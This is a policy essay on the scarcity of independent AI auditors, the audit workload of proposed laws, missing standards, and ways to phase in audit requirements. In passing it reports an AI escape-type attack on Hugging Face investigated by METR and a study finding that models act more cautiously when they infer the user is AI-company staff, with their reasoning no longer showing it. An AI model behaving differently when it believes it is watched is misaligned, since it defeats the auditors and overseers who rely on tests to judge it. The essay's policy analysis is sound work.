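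There is no agreed count of the organisations that can audit AI systems. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said that few existed. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and identified who carried out 519 evaluations. Developers had done about 353 of them (68%) themselves. The same few outside groups appeared in different developers' reports, and developers funded some of these groups. The study could count only what companies and evaluators disclosed, so it may have missed confidential tests.

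Even supporters of strong audits worry about the shortage of auditors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an auditor would face (Irwin 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's institute, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

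Independence rules shrink the pool of auditors further. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of METR's lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. A strict rule against family ties to AI companies and recent jobs at them would make audits more credible, but it would exclude some of the people who best understand the models.

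### How much work a law would create

The size of the shortage depends on what a law requires. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. The table assumes that every frontier review takes that long, that the law covers six developers, and that an auditor works 45 weeks a year. For comparison, it also includes reviews of 5,000 hiring tools at two weeks each.

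| Duty | Reviews a year | Full-time auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly compliance audit of each developer, as in Illinois | 6 | About 4 |
| A review of one catastrophic risk at each developer every 120 days | 18 | 11 |
| Separate reviews of four such risks every 120 days | 72 | 44 |
| A yearly bias audit of each hiring tool | 5,000 | About 222 |

These figures are rough, and a thorough review could take several times as long. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. But the Illinois audits would need only about 20 people even if the estimate is five times too low. A schedule like the one in the Massachusetts provision would be much harder to staff, especially if several risks each needed a full review.

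Auditing hiring tools would take more people, but their skills would be less rare. A statistician can learn to calculate an impact ratio in days. The main difficulty is the number of systems. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI points out that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that use it rather than build it. A law that covered all of those systems at once would create more work than auditors could handle, so legislators would have to begin with the uses that can do the most harm.

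AI could do some of the auditors' work. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 doing so. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. METR was still unsure whether its AI had described the evidence correctly. So AI can reduce the number of readers an audit needs, but somebody skilled has to check its work, and small evaluators may not be able to afford the AI.

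### What technical standards cover

The ISO/IEC committee on AI had published more than 20 standards by August 2026, according to the Business Software Alliance. The British Standards Institution uses one of them, ISO/IEC 24027, to test algorithms and datasets for bias. The UK government's roadmap also mentions standards for performance testing, risk assessment and cybersecurity, but says many are fairly new and not yet widely used.

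UK AISI has also published guidance for third-party evaluators, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document on best practice. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. An evaluator who followed it should produce more reliable numbers. The guidance doesn't set how dangerous a model may be before a company should hold it back, which is partly a political decision.

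The largest gap is the lack of a standard for an audit as a whole. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that nobody had yet defined a rigorous audit. That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate audit.

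A committee can't fill some gaps by agreement because the underlying science is missing. In August researchers at Transluce found that models adapt their behaviour to who they infer the user is. For example, they tend to answer staff of AI companies more cautiously. The effect was small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have identified the user. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko. A standard written today could require auditors to report this problem but not to solve it.

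AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum standard, covers access and independence but also has gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. On his reading, an evaluator could meet the standard while considering a well-paid offer from the developer under review. A legislature could fix this in a few lines without waiting for scientific advances, and California's AB 1405 already forbids auditors to seek or accept such jobs during an audit.

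### Ways to phase in a duty

Legislators don't have to choose between a full requirement now and none at all. Recent laws and proposals contain several compromises.

| Approach | Example | What it gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the duty now and start it later | Illinois | Auditors can hire and train for a known date | Nobody checks the companies in the meantime |
| Register or approve auditors first | California | The state learns who does the work and how | It may attract few auditors if nobody has to hire them |
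| Run a pilot | Connecticut | Auditors can make mistakes at low cost | The most reluctant companies may stay out |
| Begin with the company's own promises | Illinois | Auditors can check a written criterion | A company can promise very little |
| Let the state fill the gap | The bill that Representatives Jacobs and Beyer described in the autumn of 2026 | Testing can begin before private auditors are ready | The state has to recruit from the same small pool |

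Delaying a requirement helps only if someone uses the time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income. A government could also pay for practice audits during the delay and publish the mistakes, so that auditors have some experience before audits become compulsory.

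Starting with a company's own promises avoids most disputes about standards. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois goes further by having someone check the promises. Irwin calls this "fairly light touch", though stronger than any earlier measure. If the duty stays this light permanently, companies with vague frameworks will do best, so a law should specify when the duty will become stricter.

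For example, a law could require compliance audits in its first year. In the third year, auditors would also judge whether the company's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons were good enough. Reviews of the risk of losing control of an AI system might begin in the same year but lead only to a public report, because the methods are too weak to support a ban. The law would fix only the purpose of the tests, so that an agency could update them. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend separating lasting goals from practices that can change. They note that standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard, while AI can change greatly within months.

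If a stricter duty begins only once there are enough auditors, frontier developers can delay it by hiring none, since they are the auditors' main customers. A fixed date removes that incentive but may come before there are enough auditors. The EU's code of practice suggests a solution. One of its exceptions lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluator if an early search for a qualified one has failed. A law could set a date and allow the same exception, with a state tester taking over when the search fails. The failed searches would also show where auditors were scarce.

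### The cost of waiting

Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, almost 18 months before it takes effect. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If that continued, the 18 months would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but several generations of models may appear during a delay that looks short in a statute.

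The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also weakens the case for waiting. When trade groups told NTIA that audits were premature, escapes of this kind were mostly hypothetical. An audit might not have prevented the attack, and a compliance audit could have missed it. But METR's small team learned a great deal about it within weeks, so outside investigators can do useful work before the auditing profession matures.

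*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends starting with rules that produce evidence. A compliance audit produces such evidence by showing which promises auditors can check and where they lack access.

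The immaturity of the field is therefore a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute or ban a model for failing one poorly understood test, but a weak reason to delay checking whether a handful of rich companies are doing what they promised.

### How to tell whether the market is ready

The White House pledge will very soon provide some evidence of how severe the shortage of auditors is. Stan reports that the six signatories have until December 31, 2026 to hire an external auditor. If they find six different auditors with experience of frontier models, the shortage is less severe than critics say. If four of them hire the same small non-profit, or a consultancy that has never tested such a model, that will support the critics' view.

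Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how fast audit capacity grows, whether reports contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, and whether auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. The last measure can be misleading because auditors may agree by chance. Suppose two teams each review 100 of a company's claims and agree on 90. If each team accepts 90% of all claims, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). They actually agreed on only 8 more, out of a possible 18. Two teams can also agree because they miss the same errors, so researchers should include some claims they know to be false.

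A legislature could set its own thresholds before the results come in. It might decide that the market is ready for stricter audits when each developer can choose from at least three qualified teams without conflicts of interest and pairs of teams make at least 12 of those 18 further agreements. Publishing the thresholds early matters more than the exact numbers, because neither side could then change its standard after seeing the evidence.

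Waiting will have failed if three more years without a general audit requirement produce little of the auditing profession that opponents wanted to wait for. The signs in 2029 would be that developers still do about two-thirds of the evaluations in their system cards, California's registry lists almost nobody who can test a frontier model, and trade groups still call audits premature. If Illinois's first audits are nearly identical documents that miss faults a second team easily finds, opponents will have been right that the audits would be paperwork, and the state should improve them before requiring more.
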